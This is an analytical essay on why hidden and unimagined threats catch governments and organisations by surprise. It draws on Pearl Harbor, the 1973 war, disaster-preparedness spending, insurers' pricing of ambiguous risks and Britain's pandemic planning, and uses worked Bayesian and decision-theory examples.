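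Much of what later looked like noise was accurate, since Japan did attack the Dutch East Indies and the Philippines. On 27 November, the Navy Department sent its commanders a message that it told them to treat as "a war warning" (reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University). The department expected Japan to make an aggressive move within days, and inferred a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the narrow strip of land north of Malaya) or Borneo from the number and equipment of Japanese troops. War came ten days later. A commander in Hawaii who took this message seriously had good reason to expect the attack thousands of miles to the west.

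The Japanese fleet kept radio silence on its way to Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that the silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. They compare it to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark. A silent fleet may be in port or hiding at sea, and an analyst who thinks only of the first explanation will find the silence reassuring.

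News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila, in the Philippines, nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft did, yet American commanders there did not respond quickly. One reason was that intelligence officers wrongly believed the Japanese Zero fighter could not reach the Philippine airfields from Formosa, now Taiwan. They also believed, correctly, that all six of Japan's large aircraft carriers were committed to Pearl Harbor. If both beliefs had been true, Japan could not have attacked the Philippines from the air that day.

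Signals are easy to pick out after an attack. Wohlstetter compares the investigator to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first. She found that in most accounts of Pearl Harbor, memories of the noise around them had faded fastest. Psychologists have since demonstrated this kind of hindsight in experiments. Officials in 1941 may still have made serious mistakes, but how obvious a clue looks today is weak evidence of how obvious it was to them.

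### Confusing the strange with the improbable

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's 1962 book, excerpted in SKMurphy (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling writes that governments had rarely been more expectant than the American one was in 1941, but that it expected the wrong thing. Its planners were so busy with the "obvious" Japanese moves that they failed to hedge against the one Japan made.

According to Schelling, a contingency that planners have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they judge it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. This reasoning is circular and uses nothing the planners know about the enemy.

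People find threats strange when they haven't thought them through, and they go wrong when they conclude that a strange threat is improbable. How strange a move looks depends on what the planners have been thinking about, but its probability depends on what the enemy wants and can do. Strangeness is still some evidence that a move is improbable, because most bizarre scenarios never happen. But an enemy who wants surprise has a reason to choose a move that the defender finds strange.

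Dismissing a danger because it is improbable is a separate mistake, since it ignores severity. A 1 per cent chance of losing a fleet may deserve more attention than an even chance of losing a patrol boat. Writing about Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell similarly argue that the various possible attacks were relatively improbable, but their consequences were so large that tracking their probabilities could still have helped the people in charge.

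The attack on Pearl Harbor seemed less strange to Japan's leaders than to Americans. Schelling grants that it was a long shot, but so was any war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war, the attack hardly looked reckless. Record explains that in the autumn of 1941 Japan's leaders saw only two alternatives to war, economic suffocation or giving up their empire on the Asian mainland. Americans also had fixed ideas about the Japanese. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* calls such stereotypes an intelligence officer's greatest peril, because they still influence him after he has rejected the parts he knows are false.

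Schelling thought the underlying danger was a "poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely. But he also lists causes of surprise that can happen even when everyone knows what the danger is: an alarm that went off so often that someone disconnected it, a watchman who knows he will be in trouble if he wakes a superior, and contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling.

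### What Bayes' rule adds

Bayes' rule, the formula behind the Bayesian methods that forecasters use, shows that a danger people think improbable is very different from one they have not considered. For an attack, the rule can be written in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{attack planned})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no attack planned})}.$$

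This fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a signal points to an attack. Suppose analysts initially give an attack a probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and each signal is 20 times as likely if an attack is planned as if it is not. One signal raises the odds to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent. A second independent signal raises the probability to 29 per cent, and a third to 89 per cent.

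These numbers also help explain why hindsight misleads. The analysts who received the first signal would have been right to put the chance of an attack at only 2 per cent, but an investigator who looks at that signal after the attack sees how well it fits and asks how anyone could have missed it.

Now suppose the analysts start from a probability of 1 in 100,000. After three signals they reach only 7 per cent, but a fourth takes them to 62 per cent. Because they underrated the danger a hundredfold, they need one or two extra signals. If they start from a probability of zero, their estimate stays at zero however many signals arrive, because multiplying odds of zero by 20 still gives zero.

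Analysts more often leave a danger off their list of possibilities than give it a probability of zero, and evidence for it then makes them more confident of something else. For example, they might give a Japanese attack on Southeast Asia a probability of 60 per cent and one on Siberia 40 per cent. They then receive a report that would have a 2 per cent chance of appearing if the target were Southeast Asia, 0.5 per cent if it were Siberia and 40 per cent if it were Hawaii. Because Hawaii is not on their list, they raise the probability of Southeast Asia from 60 to 86 per cent, even though the report is much stronger evidence for Hawaii, the actual target.

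If they had given Hawaii just a 1 per cent chance at the start, and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, the report would have raised that chance to 22 per cent. They could also have suspected that something was missing, because the report had only a 1.4 per cent chance of appearing if their list was complete. In practice this is hard to notice, because unlikely reports arrive every day in an office that receives thousands.

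The 89 per cent probability after three signals assumes that the signals are independent. If all three reports come from one informant repeating himself, they count as a single signal, and the probability should stay at 2 per cent. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore include dependence between signals and the credibility of sources in their model, though they expect analysts would need software to use it.

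Analysts can also count the same reassurance twice. Before Egypt and Syria started the Yom Kippur War by attacking Israel in October 1973, Israeli intelligence interpreted their troop movements as an exercise. *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (Bar, 2025) recounts that American intelligence accepted this interpretation and passed it back to Israel, where it reinforced the original mistake.

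### Situational and fundamental surprise

Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, uses a distinction that Zvi Lanir developed after the 1973 war. A situational surprise comes from a known threat that analysts thought improbable in the circumstances or at that time, while a fundamental surprise comes from a scenario they never considered possible. In the Bayesian example, the first corresponds to starting at 1 in 1,000 and the second to starting at zero. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* compares situational surprise to winning the lottery, and fundamental surprise to winning without buying a ticket.

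Bar classes the 1973 attack as a situational surprise, because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were the main focus of Israeli intelligence. He attributes Pearl Harbor to misread signals, since American sanctions and Japanese aggression gave the United States reason to expect a threat. His example of a fundamental surprise is the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, whose leaders knew of the technology but thought it infeasible. The example fits his definition poorly, because people who judge something infeasible have considered it. The difference may be small in practice, since someone who has firmly dismissed an idea is unlikely to look for evidence of it.

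The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 is a better example. Foreign intelligence services relied on the Shah's secret police to tell them how stable the country was, and Bar thinks such an organisation will never admit it has failed at its main task. The foreign services did not study the religious opposition themselves, so they had little evidence to interpret.

The two kinds of surprise also differ in how long recovery takes. In 1973 the Israelis already had the means to collect intelligence on both enemies and could use them as soon as war broke out. After a fundamental surprise, an intelligence service must learn the language, society and leadership of an opponent it has ignored, and Bar believes that extra money speeds this up only slightly. The Americans faced some of the same problems after Pearl Harbor, even though they had known of the threat. They had few linguists who could read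 Japanese intercepts, and suspicion of Japanese Americans made it harder to recruit more. An unfamiliar danger can therefore take longer to act on as well as longer to notice.

People may still misread a danger after it has done its damage. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* describes a large teaching hospital that lost almost all its computer systems for 67 hours, at a direct cost of nearly $4 million. A network component had failed, but replacing it did not bring the system back. Years earlier, an abandoned project had left behind software that nobody knew was there and had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so the hospital's technicians could not correct them. The technicians concluded that they did not fully understand their system and should expect more surprises. That lesson hardly spread beyond their department, because senior leaders had first heard about the broken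 component and found that explanation much easier to understand.

This fits Lanir's view that people learn easily from situational surprises but struggle to learn from fundamental ones. *Error Information*, by Woods, Dekker and colleagues, mentions a similar case, in which people knew of a fire overseas but thought it irrelevant until they had one of their own.

### The price of a more sensitive alarm

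If analysts underrate unfamiliar dangers, they can compensate by sounding the alarm on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 tense episodes lead to an attack, and analysts watch for three independent signals. Each signal appears in 80 per cent of the episodes that lead to an attack and in 4 per cent of the others, so it is again 20 times as likely when an attack is coming.

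| Analysts sound the alarm after | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one signal | 9.9 | 1,151 | 0.9% |
| At least two signals | 9.0 | 47 | 16% |
| All three signals | 5.1 | 0.6 | 89% |

Requiring two signals instead of three catches about four more attacks and adds 46 false alarms, which most governments would probably accept. Requiring only one catches one more attack and adds about 1,100 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than roughly 1,150 times as much harm as a false alarm. A nuclear attack might do that much harm, but the answer also depends on what each alarm leads to. Israeli leaders received warnings in 1973 but hesitated to mobilise because doing so would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

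The table also assumes that commanders respond to every alarm. They probably won't if more than 99 in 100 are false, and the false alerts before Pearl Harbor did dull reactions to later signals. If commanders ignore more than about one in ten alarms under the one-signal rule, it stops fewer attacks than the two-signal rule would if they responded to every alarm.

Some alarms that look false may have been correct. Wohlstetter thought intelligence analysts were reluctant to make bold predictions because an enemy can almost always reverse the moves that a prediction is based on. Egypt and Syria are now thought to have called off an attack in May 1973, and anyone who had predicted it would have seemed wrong. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may go unnoticed even within the government. The trade-off may therefore be less severe than a count of apparent false alarms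 suggests.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because many sources of error are dilemmas with no cure. One proposed cure is worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the most dangerous explanation of the evidence. In the table, this would resemble moving from the two-signal rule to the one-signal rule. Betts considers this and the other usual proposals either impractical or likely to create new problems while solving old ones. His argument shows that no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, but some thresholds are still better than others. In the example, a government that waits for all three signals misses nearly half of the attacks, and it could avoid most of those misses with a modest increase in false alarms.

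### Precise warnings and receptive leaders

Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war may give too bleak a picture, because both were failures. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, points out that scholars discuss intelligence successes much less often, since they are harder to see and often stay classified. Failures alone can show how analysts misread unfamiliar threats, but not how often. The political scientist Erik Dahl, whom Ikani quotes, thinks such gaps in the literature have led people to misunderstand why intelligence fails to prevent surprise attacks.

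A more hopeful view is that warnings can prevent attacks if they are precise enough to act on and leaders are willing to listen. A precise warning could even alert analysts to a threat they hadn't imagined. For example, an intercepted order naming Pearl Harbor as the target would make them consider Hawaii even if no one had thought of it before.

However, precise warnings often come too late, if they come at all. By the time the last messages about a Japanese attack arrived on the morning of 7 December 1941, effective military action may no longer have been possible. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that planning around an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

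Ikani, citing Dahl, treats leaders' willingness to listen as the crucial last step. Betts thinks the major failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts failing to detect relevant data, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. If he is right, somebody had already seen and reported the danger before many of the attacks that seem to illustrate hidden threats.

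Ikani objects to scoring warnings as either successes or failures, because this hides where the process broke down. She grades three things separately, each on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether their warning reached the right people, and whether those people took it seriously. A government that ignores a good warning would score poorly only on the third, a problem that better analysts would not fix.

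Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows why the separate grades matter. American intelligence described the coming attack in great detail, and the Biden administration accepted the warning. Ikani counts this as a success, although the invasion went ahead. The United States also persistently warned the French and German governments, but they remained unconvinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani traces much of their doubt to earlier American failures, especially over Iraq's weapons two decades before.

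In Bayes' rule, distrust of a source lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose officials give an invasion a 10 per cent chance. If they trust the source and think its warning is 20 times likelier when an invasion is planned than when none is planned, the warning raises their estimate to 69 per cent. If they suspect the source exaggerates and think its warning is only twice as likely, their estimate rises to just 18 per cent. The Americans had described a possible Russian invasion to the French and German governments, but those governments did not trust the Americans enough to act on it.

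## The case that visible risks are neglected just as badly

In early 2022 the French and German governments had a detailed warning of Russia's plans to invade Ukraine and did not act on it. Some writers on risk think most disasters happen this way, after a warning that nobody acts on. In their view, people who worry about unimagined threats would do more good by getting governments and companies to deal with known ones.

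### Gray rhinos and predictable surprises

In *The Gray Rhino* (2016), Michele Wucker, a policy analyst and former financial journalist, uses the term "gray rhino" for a highly probable, high-impact danger that people can see coming and that follows a series of warnings. She offers the term as a counterpart to the "black swan", a highly improbable event that people cannot picture beforehand. In a talk, *Move Over, Black Swan* (2016), she objects that people recognise black swans only in hindsight and then use them as an excuse for having done nothing.

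Wucker's idea began with Argentina's debt crisis. In early 2001, about nine months before the country defaulted, its debt was rising and its reserves were falling. A proposal for creditors to write off about 30 per cent of the debt was circulating on Wall Street. Bankers phoned her to say that everyone thought this was necessary, but that they would lose their jobs if they said so publicly. The creditors held out and lost more than 70 per cent. Ten years later, bankers and traders discussed Greece's debt openly, and private creditors agreed to a large restructuring in early 2012, at the last minute.

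A comparison of two countries is not enough to establish that open discussion caused the difference between them, especially as a Greek collapse would also have threatened the euro. But the phone calls show that some people with money at stake understood the danger in Argentina months ahead.

The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins make a similar claim about "predictable surprises", their term for events that catch an organisation unprepared although its members had all the information needed to foresee them. One of their main examples, the attacks of September 2001, shows a problem with this definition. An organisation's members can hold all the necessary information between them without anyone having put it together. Some predictable surprises were therefore misread dangers that the people who could have acted did not see coming.

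Gray rhinos are also easier to identify after they have done their damage, so a list Wucker published in advance is a useful check. In June 2016 her top five were the fragmentation of the European Union, shocks in financial markets, political instability in the United States, climate change and the Middle East. Britain voted to leave the European Union that month. The list did not include a pandemic, although public health specialists had been warning of one for years. Even a specialist in visible dangers has to leave most of them off such a list, and a government that ignores one may have sensibly chosen to deal with another. To show neglect, one has to show that more protection would have been worth its cost.

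### Why people leave a known danger alone

Suppose a levee has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year. An official who wants to strengthen it has to find the money now, even though there is a 92 per cent chance that the old levee would hold for the next four years anyway. If a flood comes and the stronger levee holds, residents see a dry street, just as they would if there had been no danger. Wucker thinks governments account badly for the money that preparation saves, and this is one reason why.

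The same levee shows how people get used to a danger. Someone who has lived behind it for 20 years has a two in three chance of never having seen it fail, and may conclude that it is safe. By Bayes' rule, those years are only weak evidence of safety, because 20 years without a failure are only about one and a half times as likely behind a levee that could never fail as behind this one.

Responsibility for a danger is often divided as well. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) describes the roughly 1.5 million regulated underground tanks in the United States that held petrol or hazardous chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter were leaking. Testing a tank cost about $1,000 and cleaning up after a leak cost from $7,500 to more than $1 million, and many owners were reluctant to pay for either. A leak can contaminate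 groundwater that other people drink, while an owner who finds one may have to pay for the clean-up. The danger from tanks in general was visible, but individual leaks stayed undetected partly because owners had a reason not to look for them.

According to Wucker, people are least likely to deal with a danger early, when doing so would be cheapest and most likely to work. They tend to act when they panic, when they may choose badly. Her example is President Herbert Hoover, who responded to the Great Depression with the wrong measures.

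### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated what this neglect costs. They combined county-level results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending and disaster damage in each county. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They allowed for national swings and looked at changes within each county, so lasting differences between counties could not account for the results.

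Voters rewarded spending on relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000.

Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent, or about $49 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 after including later years and allowing for interest and depreciation. But from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

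The $7 estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over projects the government had already chosen, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Even so, $1.60 is more than the dollar spent, so the case for spending more does not depend on the exact figure.

The evidence gave little support to the usual explanations for the voters' behaviour. If voters credited the wrong president, they should still have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. If they had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have counted for more than earlier spending, but it made little difference. Voters did not reward very large projects either, though Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage and could not tell how many voters had heard of those projects.

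One explanation with some support is that voters may prefer cheques to public works as much as they prefer relief to prevention. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it went to local governments as grants for work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell the two preferences apart.

A later study in the journal *Political Behavior* points to a different cause, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). The researchers found that people opposed spending on disaster preparedness because they lacked information or had misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience with disasters. If the researchers are right, voters knew about the danger but not about the value of protection, and that ignorance explains part of the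 apparent neglect of a visible risk.

That ignorance may be curable. In the late 1990s a programme called Project Impact, run by the federal emergency agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' share of the vote was 1.9 per cent higher in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

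### When obscurity leads to more protection

The argument so far is that people protect themselves too little against dangers they can see. A stronger claim is that they sometimes protect themselves too much against dangers they cannot see clearly. If so, a risk's obscurity could even lead people to guard against it more.

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised some of the best-known evidence in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they were. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. Dread was high for hazards that people felt unable to control and thought could kill many at once. Unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both.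 Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of college students each ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas unfamiliarity alone had much less effect. Microwave ovens, for instance, seemed unfamiliar but caused little dread. Slovic also thought that the public had legitimate concerns that experts' estimates of deaths left out, such as whether the people who bear a risk also get the benefits. A gap between public fear and expert opinion therefore does not prove that people are overprotected. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues were nevertheless puzzled, in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), that risks experts considered minor so often caused strong public concern and large economic effects.

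Insurers provide a cleaner test because they put a price on danger. Kunreuther and colleagues asked underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price, to quote for a tank with a 1 per cent chance of a leak costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. In some versions experts agreed on the probability, and in others 1 per cent was only the best estimate and experts disagreed widely. The size of the loss was also either known or uncertain. The average premiums, before administrative costs and profit, were as follows.

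| | Loss known | Loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree | $27,000 | $32,300 |

Disagreement among the experts raised the premium by about 54 per cent when the loss was known. Economists call this reaction ambiguity aversion, a dislike of uncertain probabilities on top of the dislike of risk itself. Hogarth and Kunreuther found a much stronger reaction among actuaries, who calculate premiums. In one question, the actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computer parts that would cost $100 each to repair. There was a 1 per cent chance that all the parts would fail, and otherwise none would. The typical actuary charged about $1.20 a part when the probability was known and $11 when it was ambiguous. The higher price would have been fair if the chance of failure were 11 per cent.

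These were hypothetical contracts, and only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question. About 40 per cent of the actuaries who received a questionnaire returned a valid one, and the response rate among underwriters was about 19 per cent. But later work had similar results. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some cases, two advisers agreed that the chance of damage was 1 per cent. In others, both gave a range from 0.5 to 2 per cent, or one said 0.5 per cent and the other 2. Compared with cases where both said 1 per cent, average premiums were 25 per cent higher when both gave the range and 30 per cent higher when the advisers disagreed.

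Some of that increase may have nothing to do with ambiguity aversion. The average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so an insurer who averaged the two estimates would also charge 25 per cent more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the $1,250 that averaging gives. Their median premiums are better evidence because they rose by between 50 and 92.5 per cent, more than averaging can explain.

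A higher premium also does not by itself make the tank less likely to leak, although it may persuade the owner to have the tank inspected. If the price is too high, the owner may go without insurance. Some insurers would not quote a price at all. In interviews with Kunreuther and colleagues, reinsurers, who insure other insurers, said they would probably charge more for an unfamiliar risk or one on which experts disagreed. But if they suspected that they were missing something important, they tended to refuse cover altogether, which protects the reinsurer but leaves the tank owner without cover.

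The "missile gap" of about 1960 is an example of obscurity affecting a whole country's defences. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet government kept its missile sites secret while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about production. American agencies had to guess, and the Air Force guessed higher than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In June 1961 the agencies still jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after studying new satellite photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

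Here concealment made a danger look larger than it was, and Kennedy responded by speeding up American missile programmes in early 1961. It is hard to say how much of the build-up the mistake caused, because the build-up continued after the estimates fell, and the armed services and their suppliers had other reasons to want it. Exaggerating a threat can also be dangerous, since the other side may feel it has to build more weapons in reply.

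### Dangers that nobody has named

People who think hidden risks are harder to guard against can reply that someone had already named the danger in each of these cases. Slovic's volunteers worked from a list of hazards. The underwriters knew that the tank might leak and had a best estimate of the probability. American officials knew that Soviet missiles existed but misjudged how many. A danger nobody had imagined would not have been on Slovic's list, and nobody could have dreaded it or charged more to insure against it.

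Terrorism insurance shows how large the difference can be. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*, American insurers covered terrorism in their standard commercial policies at no charge before the attacks of September 2001. Afterward, most refused to cover it at all. The probability of a large attack had been at least as ambiguous in 2000 as it was in 2002, but it could not affect the price until insurers started to think about it. Terrorism was already a known danger, since bombers had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. A danger without such precedents would have been even less likely to raise the price.

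For undetected and unimagined dangers, the reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that obscurity brings extra protection. It is weaker for dangers that are poorly understood or only partly concealed. People know that these exist, and uncertainty about their size can make people more cautious, as it probably did with the missiles.

The argument from neglect concerns only visible dangers. Healy and Malhotra's evidence that governments spend too little on preparing for floods and earthquakes holds however well or badly governments handle hidden risks. But an annual budget of $195 million, though small relative to the damage, is still more than the budget for a danger nobody has thought of, which is zero. The evidence therefore cannot show that visible dangers fare just as badly as hidden ones.

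Once someone discovers a hidden danger, acting on it faces the same obstacles as acting on a visible one. Officials still have to spend money now for a benefit that voters may never notice. The time it takes to discover the danger therefore adds to the usual delay in acting, unless the discovery shocks people into acting much faster than they do on dangers they have long known about.

Disasters sometimes prompt governments to spend on prevention. After September 2001 the American government invested heavily in airline security, perhaps too heavily in Healy and Malhotra's opinion. Disasters can also prompt spending on dangers that were already visible. Experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but voters didn't approve $4.1 billion for flood control until 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans.

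Such shocks tend to wear off. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but not enough to explain much of so large a drop. Hurricane Betsy had led to a federal project in 1965 to improve the city's levees. Its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck. Across the country, counties that suffered more damage did not receive significantly more money for preparedness.

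A shock also has to come early enough to be useful. Satellite photographs corrected the missile estimates without anyone firing a missile, but Californians were persuaded only after a flood in another state, and people in New Orleans only after their own city flooded.

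## The case for protection that does not depend on the threat

Shocks often reveal a danger too late for the people they hit, and forecasters will always miss some dangers. A third view of hidden risks is that people can protect themselves without relying on shocks or forecasts. For example, a permanent air vent dilutes carbon monoxide even if the family in the house has never heard of the gas. If enough protection worked this way, it would matter much less whether a danger was hidden.

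Vogel and Langendörfer (2025), in *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems*, find that many standards and studies of systems that combine machines, computers and organisations divide safety measures into universal and specific ones. Universal measures include keeping spare components and dividing a network so that a failure can't spread, while a firewall against malicious software is a specific one. When a threat is hidden, nobody knows which specific measure to install, but the universal ones should still work.

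### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the case for general protection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. He accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. But he thought that most dangers are too uncertain for this, and that a society that spends heavily on the dangers it predicts has less left to deal with those it didn't foresee.

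Engineers who design mobile phone networks usually try to keep average losses low under the conditions they expect. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, show why this leaves a network unprepared for very rare disruptions. An event with probability $\varepsilon$ that causes a loss $\ell$ adds $\varepsilon\ell$ to the average loss, which shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. If a one-in-a-million event would cause 1,000 times the loss of a routine fault, it adds only a thousandth of a routine fault to the average, so a designer who looks only at the average will ignore it. Such events are also unlikely to appear in past records. Matthiesen and colleagues conclude that engineers are unlikely to make a network resilient by relying mainly on a list of threats.

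The calculation changes if the loss is large enough. An event that did a billion times as much damage as a routine fault would add as much to the average as 1,000 routine faults, and the designer would have to take it seriously. A hidden catastrophe may be left out of the average because nobody has thought to include it. Otherwise, a catastrophe is left out only if it is too rare for its size to matter, whether it is hidden or visible.

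The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb advises people to reduce their fragility instead of trying to predict shocks. He argues that it is much easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict what will break it. He calls something fragile if the harm it suffers grows disproportionately as shocks get larger. For example, if 10 more people arrive at a hospital with 100 beds and 95 patients, 5 of them have no bed. If 20 arrive, 15 have none, so doubling the shock triples the shortage. With 80 patients to begin with, the hospital could take all 20. Its managers can work this out without knowing whether the next emergency will be an epidemic or a train crash.

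### Choosing what works in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more systematic method, robust decision making, in the early 2000s. It is an alternative to what *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls the "predict-then-act" approach, in which governments rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. In robust decision making, analysts test a proposed plan against a wide range of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, then revise it and test it again. The aim is a plan that performs acceptably in many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. The analysts also agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider.

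A small example shows when this is worth doing. Suppose that a government can afford one of two measures. The specific measure prevents 90 per cent of the loss from threat A and does nothing about any other threat. The general measure prevents 40 per cent of the loss from any threat. One threat will arrive, every threat would cause the same loss, and $p$ is the chance that it will be A. On average the specific measure prevents a share $0.9p$ of the loss and the general one prevents 0.4, so the specific measure is better only if

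$$p > \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.44.$$

If the losses differ, let $L_A$ be the loss from A and $L_B$ the loss from any other threat. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > 0.8 \times \frac{L_B}{L_A}.$$

If A would do twice as much damage as the others, the specific measure is better whenever A is more than 29 per cent likely to be the threat that arrives. If A would do half as much, the threshold rises to 62 per cent.

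An incomplete list of threats can lead planners to choose the wrong measure. Suppose they list every threat they can think of, give A a 50 per cent chance, and so choose the specific measure. If there is a one in five chance that the threat that arrives is not on their list, the true chance of A is 40 per cent, and they should have chosen the general measure. They can make this correction without identifying the missing threat if they know roughly how often the threat that arrived was missing from lists like theirs.

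Planners who distrust all these probabilities can compare the losses directly. The table below sets the unprotected loss at 100. It also adds a third option, splitting the budget, on the assumption that half the money buys half the protection.

| Measure | Loss if A arrives | Loss if another threat arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 10 | 100 |
| General | 60 | 60 |
| Half the budget on each | 35 | 80 |

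A government that could not survive a loss above 70 should buy the general measure. A government that wants to limit its regret, meaning the gap between its loss and the smallest loss it could have had, would split the budget instead. Its regret would then be 25 at most, whereas it could reach 50 with the general measure alone and 40 with the specific one. Whether robustness favours general protection therefore depends on what the planners count as acceptable.

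General protection makes hidden dangers less damaging, but visible ones remain easier to guard against because people can choose between both measures. In the table, people who know that A is coming can buy the specific measure and lose 10. If A is hidden from them, the best they can do is buy the general measure and lose 60. This advantage disappears if people neglect the dangers they can see. A government that buys the specific measure only 3 times in 10 prevents 27 per cent of the loss from A on average, which is less than a general measure already in place would prevent.

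### Britain's plan for a pandemic

When COVID-19 reached Britain, the government had a pandemic plan that it believed would work against more than one disease. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into how the country coped. Her *Module 1 report* (2024), the inquiry's first, traces the plan to official risk assessments that ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency from 2005 until just before COVID-19. In 2018 officials told the incoming health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was about 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century.

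The 2019 assessment had two main scenarios for infectious disease. The influenza scenario assumed 820,000 deaths, while the scenario for other new diseases, based on SARS, assumed 200. Officials had no scenario for a new disease other than influenza that spread across the whole country. By June 2023, COVID-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the United Kingdom.

Officials thought the influenza plan would cover the gap. The government had published it in 2011 and intended it to be adaptable to other respiratory diseases, an idea summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". This was a reasonable hope, since hospitals, protective equipment and public advice are useful in most epidemics. But the government had also assumed in the plan that nobody could contain a new virus and that attempts to slow it down could not be relied on to gain time. The plan was meant to cope with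 between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

Planners who expected containment to fail had little reason to prepare containment measures. England's health service routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation for rare and dangerous infections, but it did so under a separate programme, and nobody had arranged to expand these measures for a pandemic. The same was true of border screening and quarantine. When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the 2011 plan. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told the inquiry that officials had improvised the lockdown, with no guidelines for when to impose one.

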